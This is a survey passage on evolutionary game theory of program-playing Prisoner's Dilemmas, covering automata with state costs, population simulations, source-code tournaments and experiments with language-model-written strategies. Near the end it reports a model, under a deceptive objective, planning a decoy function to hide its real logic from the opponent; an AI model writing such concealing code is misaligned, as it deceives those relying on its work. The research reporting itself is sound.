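DefectBot fails this test. Grim trigger loses one round to DefectBot, which doesn't affect its average, so the two tie at the first step. At the second step, grim trigger earns 2 against its own copy, while DefectBot earns only 1 against grim trigger. Grim trigger also fails, because CooperateBot ties with it at both steps and has fewer states. Binmore and Samuelson found that only outcomes with the highest total payoff survive, so the players in a stable population cooperate in almost every round.

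Their example of a stable machine is Tat-for-Tit, which has two states. It defects in the first round, and after that it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round. Two copies defect once and then cooperate forever. Against CooperateBot the moves never match, so Tat-for-Tit defects in every round and averages 3. *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* (Schlag, 1993) also notes that Tat-for-Tit exploits machines that always cooperate. This exploitation keeps Tat-for-Tit stable. If Tat-for-Tit cooperated with CooperateBot, CooperateBot would displace it, just as it displaces grim trigger.

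Tat-for-Tit's punishment is too short to deter defection under some payoffs. DefectBot earns 1 and 3 against it in alternate rounds, an average of 2, which is the same as each of two copies of Tat-for-Tit earns against the other. With Schlag's payoffs, DefectBot would average 2.5 and each copy would average 3, so a single round of punishment is enough.

Cooper (1996), in *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity*, replaced the tie-breaking rule with a fee subtracted from players' payoffs, and Binmore and Samuelson's result no longer held. Muhammad and Joseph report that Cooper found that, if the fee is small enough, stable machines can earn average payoffs arbitrarily close to any value between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. "Stable" is weaker here, since mutants may tie with the usual machine but not beat it. Van Veelen and García (2012) proved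 in *In and out of Equilibrium II* that such a stable machine must defect in its first round if each round may be the last.

Cooper attributed the difference to the size of the fee. Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, argued that it comes from Binmore and Samuelson's unusual test, which considers the number of states last. Volij's example is a three-state machine that cooperates until the opponent's second defection and then defects forever. A two-state machine that defects until the opponent cooperates, and then cooperates forever, gets the same average against it with one state fewer, so a player facing the three-state machine should switch to the two-state machine. But the two-state machine defects forever against its own copy, so it fails at the second step and the test never reaches the number of states. A machine can therefore pass the test without being in equilibrium with itself.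 Volij's explanation is convincing because the standard definition of evolutionary stability leads to the same result for either kind of fee.

Volij proved that DefectBot is the only machine that is evolutionarily stable in the standard sense. Any larger machine that is in equilibrium with its copy has a look-alike that makes the same moves but ignores what the opponent does. Binmore and Samuelson called these look-alikes "toothless". They can spread by neutral drift, and DefectBot can then exploit them, much as it exploits CooperateBots that have drifted in among FairBots. A charge per state doesn't stop them from spreading, because they have the same number of states as the machines they imitate.

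Mistakes can change these results, since a punishment state that a machine sometimes uses may be worth its fee. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2018) leaves out the fee and assumes that players occasionally make the wrong move. If players are patient and mistakes are rare, win-stay-lose-shift is guaranteed to resist an invasion of a given size by an arbitrary mix of strategies, but DefectBot and grim trigger are not. Win-stay-lose-shift follows the same rule as Tat-for-Tit but usually starts by cooperating. It exploits CooperateBot only by accident. After one mistaken defection, the two players' moves no longer match, so it keeps defecting until the next mistake.

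### The password machine

Muhammad and Joseph calculated how high the charge for memory can be before mutual cooperation fails. Their machine has N + 1 states. It defects in the first N, which form a "password" of N defections, and cooperates in the last. During the password, it moves to the next state only if the opponent defects. Once in the last state, it stays there as long as the opponent cooperates. Any other move by the opponent sends it back to the start. Tat-for-Tit is the version with N = 1.

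Two copies defect together N times and then cooperate forever. The initial defections don't affect the average payoff, so each player earns 2 − λ(N + 1).

DefectBot also gets through the password, but then defects on the cooperating state and has to start again. It earns 1 in each of N rounds and 3 in the next, which averages (N + 3)/(N + 1), and it pays for one state. The password machines are in equilibrium if

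2 − λ(N + 1) ≥ (N + 3)/(N + 1) − λ,

which simplifies to λ ≤ (N − 1)/(N(N + 1)). For other payoffs the limit is

g(N) = [N(R − P) − (T − R)] / [N(N + 1)],

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator.

| N | States | DefectBot's repeating payoffs | DefectBot's average | Highest fee per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
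| 1 | 2 | 1, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 1.67 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1.5 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1.4 | 3/20 |
| 5 | 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1.33 | 2/15 |

A longer password reduces DefectBot's payoff but requires more states. The best compromise is N = 2 or N = 3, and with either value, players gain nothing by switching to DefectBot as long as the fee is at most one sixth. With N = 2 and a fee of 0.1, for example, the password machines earn 1.7 each, while a player who switched to DefectBot would earn about 1.57.

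No smaller machine can get the same cooperation. To give the password, a machine has to defect N times in a row and then cooperate, although the opponent makes the same move each time. A machine with N or fewer states must return to an earlier state before it finishes. Because the opponent's move doesn't change, the machine then repeats the same loop of defecting states and never cooperates. The partner therefore needs at least N + 1 states to get the opponent's cooperation, and it is charged for all of them.

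Muhammad and Joseph also proved that no other design withstands a higher fee. In any equilibrium that ends in permanent cooperation, a machine has no spare states, and all its defecting states belong to the opening. When the opponent defects, each defecting state moves the machine to the next state in the opening, so it can't defect forever. DefectBot therefore gets a 3 from an n-state machine at least once every n rounds, and from the password machine exactly once every n rounds.

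Any positive fee also rules out some payoffs that were possible when states carried no fee, because it limits the size of the machines. With a fee of 0.1 and the usual payoffs, no machine in an equilibrium can have more than 21 states. There are finitely many such machines, so there are finitely many equilibrium payoffs. If the fee is above 1, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

The password equilibrium is not semi-perfect because, once the password is over, each player would rather switch to CooperateBot and stop incurring the charge for the opening states. Turn-taking avoids this problem because both its states stay in use, and it can also withstand higher charges. For payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Muhammad and Joseph's bounds put the highest charge it can withstand at exactly one half, three times the limit for mutual cooperation. When the charge is too high to sustain mutual cooperation,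 which averages 2, players may therefore end up taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 1.5.

### Why CooperateBot has to do badly

The password machine never gets past its first state against CooperateBot, because it moves forward only when the opponent defects. It therefore defects forever and averages 3, while CooperateBot averages 0.

Every machine that sustains cooperation under a fee must defect against CooperateBot at least some of the time, though another machine might treat it less badly. Suppose two machines with n states each end up cooperating permanently. A player who switches to CooperateBot saves λ(n − 1) in fees, so in equilibrium the switch must reduce the player's payoff from the game by at least that much. CooperateBot earns 2 in each round in which the opponent cooperates and 0 in every other round, so the opponent must defect against it in at least a fraction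 λ(n − 1)/2 of the rounds. For three states and a fee of 0.1, that is one round in ten.

The same reasoning applies to one-shot programs. Two cooperating programs that each carry a larger charge than CooperateBot can be in a pure equilibrium only if each would defect against CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so it fails this condition however small the charge. PrudentBot meets the condition, but that isn't sufficient, because a player may be able to reduce its charge in some other way.

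### The password machine and PrudentBot

Two PrudentBots aren't in equilibrium under Garrabrant's charge, because FairBot gets the same cooperation from PrudentBot with a smaller charge. But two password machines can be in a pure equilibrium, because no machine with fewer states can get lasting cooperation from a password machine.

This has other drawbacks for the password machine. The next table compares PrudentBot in the one-shot game with the password machine for N = 2 in the repeated game, before any charges. In the repeated game, grim trigger replaces FairBot as the conditional cooperator that does not exploit CooperateBot.

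| Opponent | PrudentBot earns | Password machine averages |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 0.67 |
| FairBot or grim trigger | 2 | 0.67 |
| Own copy | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot is unexploitable, but the password machine cooperates with DefectBot in every third round and earns 0 in that round. Its opening defection also sets off grim trigger, and the two never cooperate in the same round after that. Password machines with different password lengths would also have trouble cooperating. With N = 2 against N = 3, the machine with the shorter password cooperates too early, and both return to the start. CliqueBot similarly defects against partners that would have cooperated with it.

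PrudentBot avoids these losses because it can read its opponent's source code and learn how the opponent would treat DefectBot without defecting itself. A machine in the repeated game can tell grim trigger from CooperateBot only by defecting, after which grim trigger never cooperates again. Any machine that tries to find and exploit CooperateBots therefore does badly in a population that consists mostly of grim triggers. A PrudentBot among FairBots risks only the charge for its second check.

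### Passwords for one-shot programs

In an endless game, programs can give a password during a few opening rounds of mutual defection, because those rounds do not change the average payoff. One-shot programs have no opening rounds, and the first defection decides the outcome, so any proof that a partner has done its share must come from the partner's source code.

CliqueBot already works this way, and two CliqueBots remain in strict equilibrium as long as the charge for comparing two texts is less than 1. In the repeated game, no equilibrium between machines with more than one state can be strict, because each machine has look-alikes that play the same moves in equilibrium but don't punish defection. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with its look-alikes, because their text differs from its own.

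A less narrow design would be a FairBot that also requires the opponent's text to be at least as long as its own. Two copies meet this condition, so they cooperate by the same argument from Löb's theorem as two FairBots. If the charge depends only on length, nobody gains by switching, because a shorter program loses the other's cooperation and a longer one incurs a larger charge. But a CooperateBot, which cooperates unconditionally, could be padded with comments to the same length. It would then incur the same charge and receive the same cooperation, so it could spread by drift. An added charge for running time would give the padded CooperateBot an advantage, since it doesn't search for a proof and would incur a smaller charge than the program it faces.

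Modal agents respond only to behaviour, so they can't use program length. For them, Garrabrant's conjecture amounts to the claim that no behaviour can serve as a password.

Rubinstein's stricter requirement matters less for one-shot programs. In the repeated game, a player can remove the punishment states partway through undetected, because the opponent's machine receives only moves as input. Players who submit one-shot programs can't change them during play, and anything they leave out beforehand is missing from the text that the opponent reads.

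## Population simulations: which programs survive selection

A game can have many equilibria, and a population of players may reach only some of them. Researchers study this by simulating populations in which successful programs spread. When checking doesn't reduce a program's payoff, DupocBots usually survive alongside CooperateBots. When it does, cooperation can collapse, and what happens next depends mainly on how easily conditional cooperators can return.

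### Replicator dynamics

The standard model of such a population is replicator dynamics. A type's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less:

growth of type i's share = (share of type i) × (payoff of type i − average payoff)

In a population of 50% FairBots, 30% CooperateBots and 20% DefectBots, with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the FairBots earn 1.8 each and the other two types earn 1.6. The average payoff is 1.7, so the FairBots' share grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percentage points per unit of time.

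The equation describes an infinite population, where chance plays no role. Programs with equal payoffs keep their relative shares, so there is no neutral drift. A program never dies out completely, and can recover even from a share of one in a billion.

In a finite population, chance affects which programs survive, and rare ones tend to disappear. A common model is the Wright–Fisher process, in which each member of the next generation copies a random member of the current one, with better earners more likely to be copied. Simulations usually add mutation, which occasionally gives a player a new program.

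### Eight programs with machine-checked outcomes

Duclaux and colleagues applied replicator dynamics to eight programs. A program receives 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. The programs form 36 pairings, including each program paired with a copy of itself. Lean verified the outcomes of 34. The other two, marked with an asterisk below, depend on the bounded consistency problem. The table gives the row program's payoff.

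| Program | Cooperates if | CooperateBot | Own copy | DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | never | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | the opponent defects against DefectBot | 3 | 0 | −1* |
| OBot | the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | the opponent defects against DefectBot and passes one of two other tests | 3 | 2 | −1* |
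| DupocBot | it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| CupodBot | it finds no proof that the opponent defects | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Duclaux and colleagues found 21 extreme equilibria. These are corner points, and mixing them produces all the other equilibria. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Mixtures a player can use | Chance of mutual cooperation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
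| Full cooperation (16 equilibria) | DupocBot alone; 1/3 DupocBot and 2/3 CooperateBot; 1/3 DupocBot and 2/3 TitForTatBot; 1/9 DupocBot, 2/3 CooperateBot and 2/9 TitForTatBot | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation (1) | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot and 1/6 EBot | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection (4) | DefectBot alone; 2/3 DefectBot and 1/3 OBot | 0 | 0 |

The first group has 16 members because each player can use any of its four mixtures. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9.

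The figure of 1/9 comes from requiring that neither DefectBot nor OBot could invade by earning more than the residents. Let x be the share of CooperateBots and z the share of TitForTatBots, with DupocBots making up the rest. Every resident earns 2. DefectBot would earn 3x, so x can be at most 2/3. OBot would earn 2 from each CooperateBot and 3 from each TitForTatBot, which cooperates with OBot because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot. So 2x + 3z can be at most 2. Together, CooperateBots and TitForTatBots can therefore make up at most 2/3 + 2/9 = 8/9 of the population, so DupocBots must make up at least 1/9.

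Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random to see which equilibria they would reach. All of them reached full cooperation. CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot survived together in 955 runs. CooperateBot alone died out in 30 runs, TitForTatBot alone in 7, and both in the other 8, which left only DupocBot. DupocBot's final share ranged from 15% to 100% across all runs.

No run ended in mutual defection, although it is an equilibrium, because DupocBots can invade a population of DefectBots when checking is free.

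The result held up fairly well when Duclaux and colleagues changed the set of programs. Without CupodBot, all runs reached full cooperation. When they added two "troll" programs to the original eight, 97.5% of runs reached it. One of the trolls cooperates with every program except DupocBot, so it gives DefectBots a payoff of 3 and DupocBots nothing. Adding CIMCIC and a related program brought the figure back to 100%, because CIMCIC treats the original eight programs as DupocBot does, but the troll cooperates with it. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about the two unproved outcomes, 95.9% of runs reached full cooperation.

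Most of the failed populations were still at full defection when the simulation ended after a billion units of time, but they may have been recovering very slowly. When DupocBots make up a tiny share y of a population of defectors, they earn about 2y more than average, so their share grows at a rate of about 2y². Recovery takes about 1/(2y) units of time, or 5 billion for a share of one in ten billion. A real population would have lost its last DupocBot long before then.

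### What the eight-program simulation leaves out

The simulation shows that these populations tend to reach cooperation when checking doesn't reduce a program's payoff, but it is much weaker evidence that they would keep cooperating. Once only CooperateBots, DupocBots and TitForTatBots remain, they all earn 2 and their shares stop changing. In a finite population the shares would drift, and DefectBots could invade once CooperateBots passed two thirds of the population. OBots could also invade once TitForTatBots passed two thirds, even if there were no CooperateBots.

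The model also has no penalty for complexity. Even a small penalty for proof search would give CooperateBots an advantage over DupocBots in the final mixture, and their share would grow past a safe level. Each program also starts with one eighth of the population on average, so the simulation rarely tests whether a few DupocBots could spread among defectors.

Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs with limited information about each other. Each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing, and cooperates if the total probability of those it would cooperate with is above a threshold. With a threshold of 80% and signals based on how programs behave, every population defected when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, and every population reached full cooperation at 48%. With a threshold of 100%, cooperation required complete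 information. So whether DupocBot is selected depends on fairly reliable access to the opponent's program, even when checking is free.

### EBot and the missing PrudentBot

EBot is the program in the main set closest to PrudentBot. The other two tests in its rule are whether the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot and whether it cooperates with MirrorBot, a small test program that copies whatever its opponent does to it. The MirrorBot test is there for EBot's own copies, which fail the CooperateBot test because they exploit CooperateBot.

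TitForTatBot defects against EBot because EBot exploits CooperateBot, but it passes EBot's tests, so EBot cooperates and gets −1. EBot also gets −1 against DupocBot if there is no short enough proof that EBot cooperates, which Duclaux and colleagues assume by convention. If there is such a proof, EBot gets 2.

The main set does not include PrudentBot, but Duclaux and colleagues separately worked out how a version with limited proof length would play. It defects against DupocBot and its own copy under their convention, but cooperates with both under the other assumption. PrudentBot and TitForTatBot defect against each other under either assumption.

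These outcomes are enough to calculate when each program could invade a population of CooperateBots, DupocBots and TitForTatBots. As before, x is the share of CooperateBots and z the share of TitForTatBots.

| Newcomer | Payoff by the convention | Invades when | Payoff if short proofs exist | Invades when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 3x | x > 2/3 | 3x | x > 2/3 |
| EBot | 4x − 1 | x > 3/4 | 2 + x − 3z | x > 3z |
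| PrudentBot | 3x | x > 2/3 | 2 + x − 2z | x > 2z |

By the convention, EBot is worse than DefectBot at exploiting CooperateBots in such a population, and PrudentBot is no better. If short proofs exist, both can invade when CooperateBots are still rare, unless there are enough TitForTatBots. TitForTatBots therefore protect CooperateBots from exploitation, and in this model they lose nothing by doing so.

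Duclaux and colleagues write that the fully cooperative group is unchanged if short proofs exist, but their own outcomes imply that a mixture of 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DupocBot is no longer an equilibrium, because EBot would earn 2.67 against it. The other three mixtures remain equilibria, so DupocBot's minimum share is still 1/9. The convention therefore affects what happens to CooperateBots, but not the broader conclusion that cooperation survives.

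### Defection and small fees in repeated games

The evidence on complexity costs is better for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because van Veelen and García simulated finite populations in which a player's payoff is reduced for each state of its machine. The game's payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, so it lasts nearly seven rounds on average when δ = 0.85.

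They proved that any positive fee gives DefectBot a uniform invasion barrier. This is a share of the population below which every possible mutant earns less than DefectBot. With their payoffs, the barrier is

(1 − δ + k) / 2δ,

where k is the fee per state. The 1 − δ reflects what tit for tat loses by cooperating with DefectBot in the first round, and k is the fee for its second state. For δ = 0.85 and k = 0.01, the barrier is 9.4%. No cooperative strategy has this kind of protection, so one might expect defection to dominate whenever complexity has a cost.

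The simulations don't support this when fees are small. Van Veelen and García report that average cooperation can be anywhere between zero and its level without fees, depending on the fee and population size. They tried fees of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0. In games that never end, cooperation was close to zero with a fee of 0.1 and rose towards its no-fee level as the fee fell. In separate simulations with a fee of 0.01 and δ = 0.85, larger populations cooperated less.

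Populations get past the barrier by indirect invasion, in which the spread of one mutant lets another invade. This can create cooperation as well as destroy it. For example, a machine that defects until its opponent cooperates, and then cooperates forever, always defects among DefectBots. It therefore scores the same as they do, apart from the penalty for one extra state. If the penalty is tiny, the machine can spread by chance. A mutant that cooperates from the start can then invade, because it loses only the first round against the machine.

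A fee makes the machine less likely to spread and punishment states more likely to be lost, so even a small fee reduces cooperation somewhat. Both effects are stronger in larger populations, because luck can easily outweigh a disadvantage of 0.01 among ten players but rarely does among a thousand.

In games that never end, van Veelen and García found that average cooperation stayed below 100% even without a fee. Some machines cooperate only part of the time and permanently punish any opponent that deviates from that pattern, so a mutant can't move toward more cooperation with them without triggering the punishment.

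García and van Veelen conclude that, in the game without fees, every equilibrium has some path of indirect invasion leading out of it if the game is likely enough to continue and the set of strategies is unrestricted. More sophisticated strategies don't remove this instability. They argue that the level of cooperation depends more on how mutation produces new strategies than on how sophisticated the strategies are.

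This also makes short simulations unreliable. García and van Veelen point out that cooperation emerged in some early studies, but these ran for at most 1,000 generations, which was too short to show whether it would collapse. Studies that found prominent cycles ran for up to 90,000 generations.

### Cycles with a costly tit for tat

*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studies a simpler population with only three strategies: DefectBot, CooperateBot and a tit for tat that carries a complexity cost. Only DefectBot is in strict equilibrium with its own copy. Yet in a finite population with mutation, the prevailing strategy changes from DefectBot to tit for tat, then to CooperateBot, and back to DefectBot, and tit for tat can prevail almost all the time.

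The three steps take different amounts of time. DefectBots replace CooperateBots quickly because they earn much more. Tit for tat can also replace DefectBots fairly quickly if the game has many rounds, since a few tit-for-tat players gain a lot from meeting one another. But CooperateBots replace tit for tat slowly, because their only advantage is avoiding the small penalty for complexity. The population therefore spends most of its time in the slow shift from tit for tat to CooperateBots.

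With a higher cost or a larger population, the step from DefectBot to tit for tat can be the slow one. Van Veelen and García explain that the population then spends most of its time defecting. It still cycles, with occasional outbreaks of cooperation between long periods of defection.

Cycles can also occur in an infinite population if mutation continues. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) added mutation to replicator dynamics for the same three strategies. For some combinations of the mutation rate and the amount deducted from tit for tat's payoff, the population settled into regular oscillations.

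### When drift leads to collapse

In all these models, CooperateBots allow DefectBots to spread if they become common enough. Whether the resulting collapse of cooperation lasts depends first on how many conditional cooperators it takes to reverse it. The next table gives the smallest number of conditional cooperators that would earn more than the DefectBots in a population of 100. Players never meet themselves, and the payoffs are the usual ones for FairBot and those of van Veelen and García for tit for tat.

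| Conditional cooperator | Charge | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot, one-shot game | none | 2 |
| FairBot, one-shot game | 0.1 for the proof search | 11 |
| Tit for tat, endless game | 0.01 per state | 2 |
| Tit for tat, endless game | 0.1 per state | 6 |
| Tit for tat, δ = 0.85 | 0.01 per state | 11 |

Mutation and chance soon restore cooperation when two FairBots are enough, and the population cycles. When eleven are needed, the first ten have to spread while earning less than the DefectBots around them. In a population of 10,000 with the same charge of 0.1, more than a thousand FairBots would have to appear by chance, so the collapse is effectively permanent.

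The outcome of selection also depends on which mutants arise. Most models assume that mutation is equally likely to produce any strategy. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, dropped this assumption for reciprocal strategies in the repeated game and for the punishment of free riders. In both cases, the alternative assumptions they considered plausible led to less cooperation.

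Mutation seems especially unlikely to produce every type equally often when the types are programs. Deleting FairBot's proof search can leave a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, but a random change to either of those will hardly ever produce a working proof search. Under Fudenberg and Imhof's method for rare mutations, which Traulsen and Hauert also describe, a population of 100 spends about 97% of its time as FairBots if all mutations are equally common and the proof search doesn't reduce FairBot's payoff. If mutations to FairBot are a hundred times rarer than the others, that share falls to about 33%, and the population consists of DefectBots for most of the remaining time. Simplicity can therefore favour DefectBots even when running a more complex program carries no penalty.

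A population can also avoid collapse if some other program stops CooperateBots from becoming too common, as PrudentBot does in Garrabrant's simulated cycles. The three-strategy models of the repeated game have no such program. In the eight-program set, EBot could do this only if DupocBot can find a short enough proof that EBot will cooperate.

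## Tournaments: programs and written strategies matched against each other

Players choose which programs compete in a tournament, usually without knowing what others will submit, whereas researchers make that choice in population models. Tournaments therefore give some evidence about how often people submit CooperateBots. This matters because PrudentBot's second check gains it nothing unless someone submits one.

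### The 2013 source-code tournament

Alex Mennen organized a one-shot source-code tournament on the web forum LessWrong in 2013, setting the rules and running the matches. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) mistakenly credits it to Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of Barasz. Mennen knew of no earlier tournament of this kind, although another forum member had already invited entries for a repeated version.

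Each entry was a function in the programming language Scheme. It received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Every program played every other program once, and no program played a copy of itself. The program with the highest total score won half a bitcoin.

Mennen received 21 entries. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three scored 39, 38 and 36 points without reading their opponents' code. The winner defected at random 80% of the time, and the other two did so 50% of the time.

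Glass concludes that attempts to analyse opponents failed badly. But luck had a large effect on the scores from a single round of matches. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28, and the rankings changed when one participant reran the tournament 100 times.

| Entry | Behaviour | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | cooperated only with the CooperateBots | 33 | 37.1 |
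| selbram | simulated its opponents, but defected in every original match | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| Two coin-tossers | cooperated at random half the time | 38 and 36 | 32.0 and 32.5 |
| Three CooperateBots | always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 each |

The two programs that did best on average examined their opponents but hardly ever cooperated. Their success is better evidence of how the other entries behaved than of the value of analysis. All but two of the programs that cooperated with selbram's entry would also have cooperated with DefectBot. Nobody entered DefectBot, but it would probably have finished near the top.

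Participants suggested several reasons why so many people ignored the source code. With only one round, an erratic program has a fair chance of winning by luck. Simulation is also unreliable against random programs, because they may cooperate when simulated and then defect in the real match. Many entrants didn't know Scheme well or didn't have time to write anything complicated. Those who did write complicated programs mostly prepared for other complicated programs and neglected the simple ones that made up much of the field.

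The longest programs still did fairly well. One participant who read the code singled out four "big programs", which finished second, fourth, fifth and fourteenth on average. The one that finished fourteenth had a bug that made it crash against many opponents.

### Why entrants spared CooperateBot

The CooperateBots finished sixteenth to eighteenth on average. One entrant submitted CooperateBot because people in the pre-tournament discussion seemed more interested in enforcing cooperation than in exploiting the naive. This entrant expected the clever programs to cooperate with CooperateBot and perhaps fail to cooperate with each other. Another found the more complex designs too hard to write in Scheme, and had also simulated the proposed strategies in Python. CooperateBot did well in that simulation because many of the strategies tested how an opponent treated CooperateBot.

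Such tests were a prominent idea. Like TitForTatBot, the sample entry in Mennen's rules cooperated only with programs that would cooperate with CooperateBot. Forum members called programs with this rule JusticeBots.

One entrant, nshepperd, gave up exploitation because the program might meet JusticeBots. The first version, which was close to PrudentBot, cooperated only if the opponent would cooperate whenever the program did and would defect against DefectBot. But the second condition would have made the program defect against CooperateBot, and JusticeBots would then have defected against it. So nshepperd removed that condition, which left a program much like CIMCIC. When the results showed three CooperateBots, nshepperd thought that removing it had probably been a mistake. This was the program that crashed, so the results don't show whether nshepperd was right.

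In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Quinn explains that the program cooperated with CooperateBots in the hope of tricking another entry. A program that cooperates only with CooperateBot passes a JusticeBot's test and can then defect against the JusticeBot. Quinn was annoyed to find three real CooperateBots in the field, since cooperating with each of them earned fewer points than defecting would have.

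The program also waited nine seconds before defecting. An opponent that simulated it more than once would run out of time and score 0, while Quinn still got the 1 point for mutual defection. The delay didn't raise Quinn's own score, but lowering an opponent's score helps in a contest where only first place wins a prize.

### The 2014 simulation tournament

Another forum member ran a tournament the next year with different rules. Each match lasted 100 rounds. Programs couldn't read each other's source code, but they could simulate an opponent's response to any history of moves. After all the programs had played each other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest played again until there was a winner or a tie. The organiser repeated the tournament 1,000 times with the same 11 programs.

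In 963 of the repetitions, the same three programs tied in the final. All three used simulation to check whether the opponent would punish a defection, cooperated if it would, and otherwise defected. One of them, CheeseBot, also used a version of PrudentBot's second check, defecting against any opponent that did not defect against DefectBot.

These programs would have exploited a CooperateBot, but nobody entered one. DavidMonRoBot tied with CheeseBot for first place overall. Its author had expected the exploiting code to help in the early stages, against the organiser's sample programs, but the organiser left those out. The author concluded that plain tit for tat would have done about as well.

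Neither the shortest program, DefectBot, nor the longest, Pip, ever got past the first stage. Pip had almost 500 lines of code and defected against its own copy. SimHatingTitForTat, which used no simulation, had the second-highest average score. It played tit for tat but defected against any opponent that had ever departed from tit for tat.

Together, the two tournaments give little reason to sacrifice much to exploit CooperateBots. Three of the 21 entries in the first were CooperateBots and none of the 11 in the second were, and the entrants in both were hobbyists who had read the same forum discussions.

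### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. They first tested whether models could understand such code, using a test much like the one a JusticeBot runs on its opponent. The models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one at a time, and predicted whether each would cooperate with CooperateBot in all ten rounds. The best model tested, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the programs when their class names were hidden, and about 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

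In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi K2 each wrote a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds. Each copy then saw the other's code and the results, and wrote a new program. This happened ten times in each of ten runs. The programs could also read each other's current code as they played. The payoffs were 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

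The models also played the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the models one of three objectives. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified how each program responded to the opponent's previous one.

| Objective | Instruction | Typical response |
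|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximisation | maximise the score and defend it | a mixture of exploitation attempts and countermeasures |
| Cooperative payoff maximisation | maximise the score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but defend it if necessary | mostly countermeasures, some imitation and few exploitation attempts |
| Deceptive payoff maximisation | maximise the score and consider misleading the opponent | the most exploitation attempts, and the only frequent use of feints |

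After the first round of writing, only 9.9% of the responses did not depend on the opponent's previous program. An "exploitation attempt" meant any use of a weakness the model had identified, correctly or not, so these results don't measure how often programs exploited unconditional cooperators.

GPT-4o also read the models' written plans, which could differ from the code. One Coin Game plan, written by a model with the deceptive objective, included a decoy function that would look like a simple greedy rule and hide the real calculation. The finished program contained the calculation but not the decoy.

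All three types generally did best against the cooperative type but exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive type didn't substantially outscore its opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs in replicator dynamics. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive type were stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mixture. The types in this analysis are instructions to a model, and each instruction produced many different programs.

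The programs that models wrote for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma became simpler with each rewrite, both in the number of paths through the code and in an estimate of how hard it was to understand. They also made less use of the opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner explain that the models soon found variants of tit for tat, which are short, nearly optimal and hard to exploit. In the Coin Game, the programs became more complex for most of the experiment.

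Tit for tat cooperates with CooperateBot in every round, so as the programs here became simpler, they also became more generous. But the experiment doesn't compare the payoffs of short and long programs written for the same game. Tit for tat is also common in the models' training data. It relies on seeing the opponent's earlier moves, which don't exist in a one-shot game, so a one-shot program can't drop the analysis of source code in the same way.

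A smaller experiment tested a looser version of CliqueBot. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation. Code similarity may not be the reason, because the instructions also recommended tit for tat as a fallback, which would produce the same pattern.

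The same instructions suggested that a program of fewer than five lines was probably simple and perhaps safe to cooperate with, while a long, complex one called for caution. If players read code this way, a short program has an advantage unrelated to the effort of writing it or the computation needed to run it.

### The Open-Strategy Dictator Game

Glass replaces programs with short texts in English. They play a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. The dictator has 60 units and can either share them equally or take them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' texts and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy in the pool, including a copy of itself.

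A player who receives v units gets a payoff of ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing gives both players ln 31, or 3.43. Taking gives the dictator ln 61, or 4.11, and the recipient nothing. A player's total from the two roles has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Opponent shares | Opponent takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player shares** | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| **Player takes** | 7.55 | 4.11 |

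In Glass's game, sharing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.68 and raises the other player's by 3.43, which is 5.07 times as much. With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, only twice as much.

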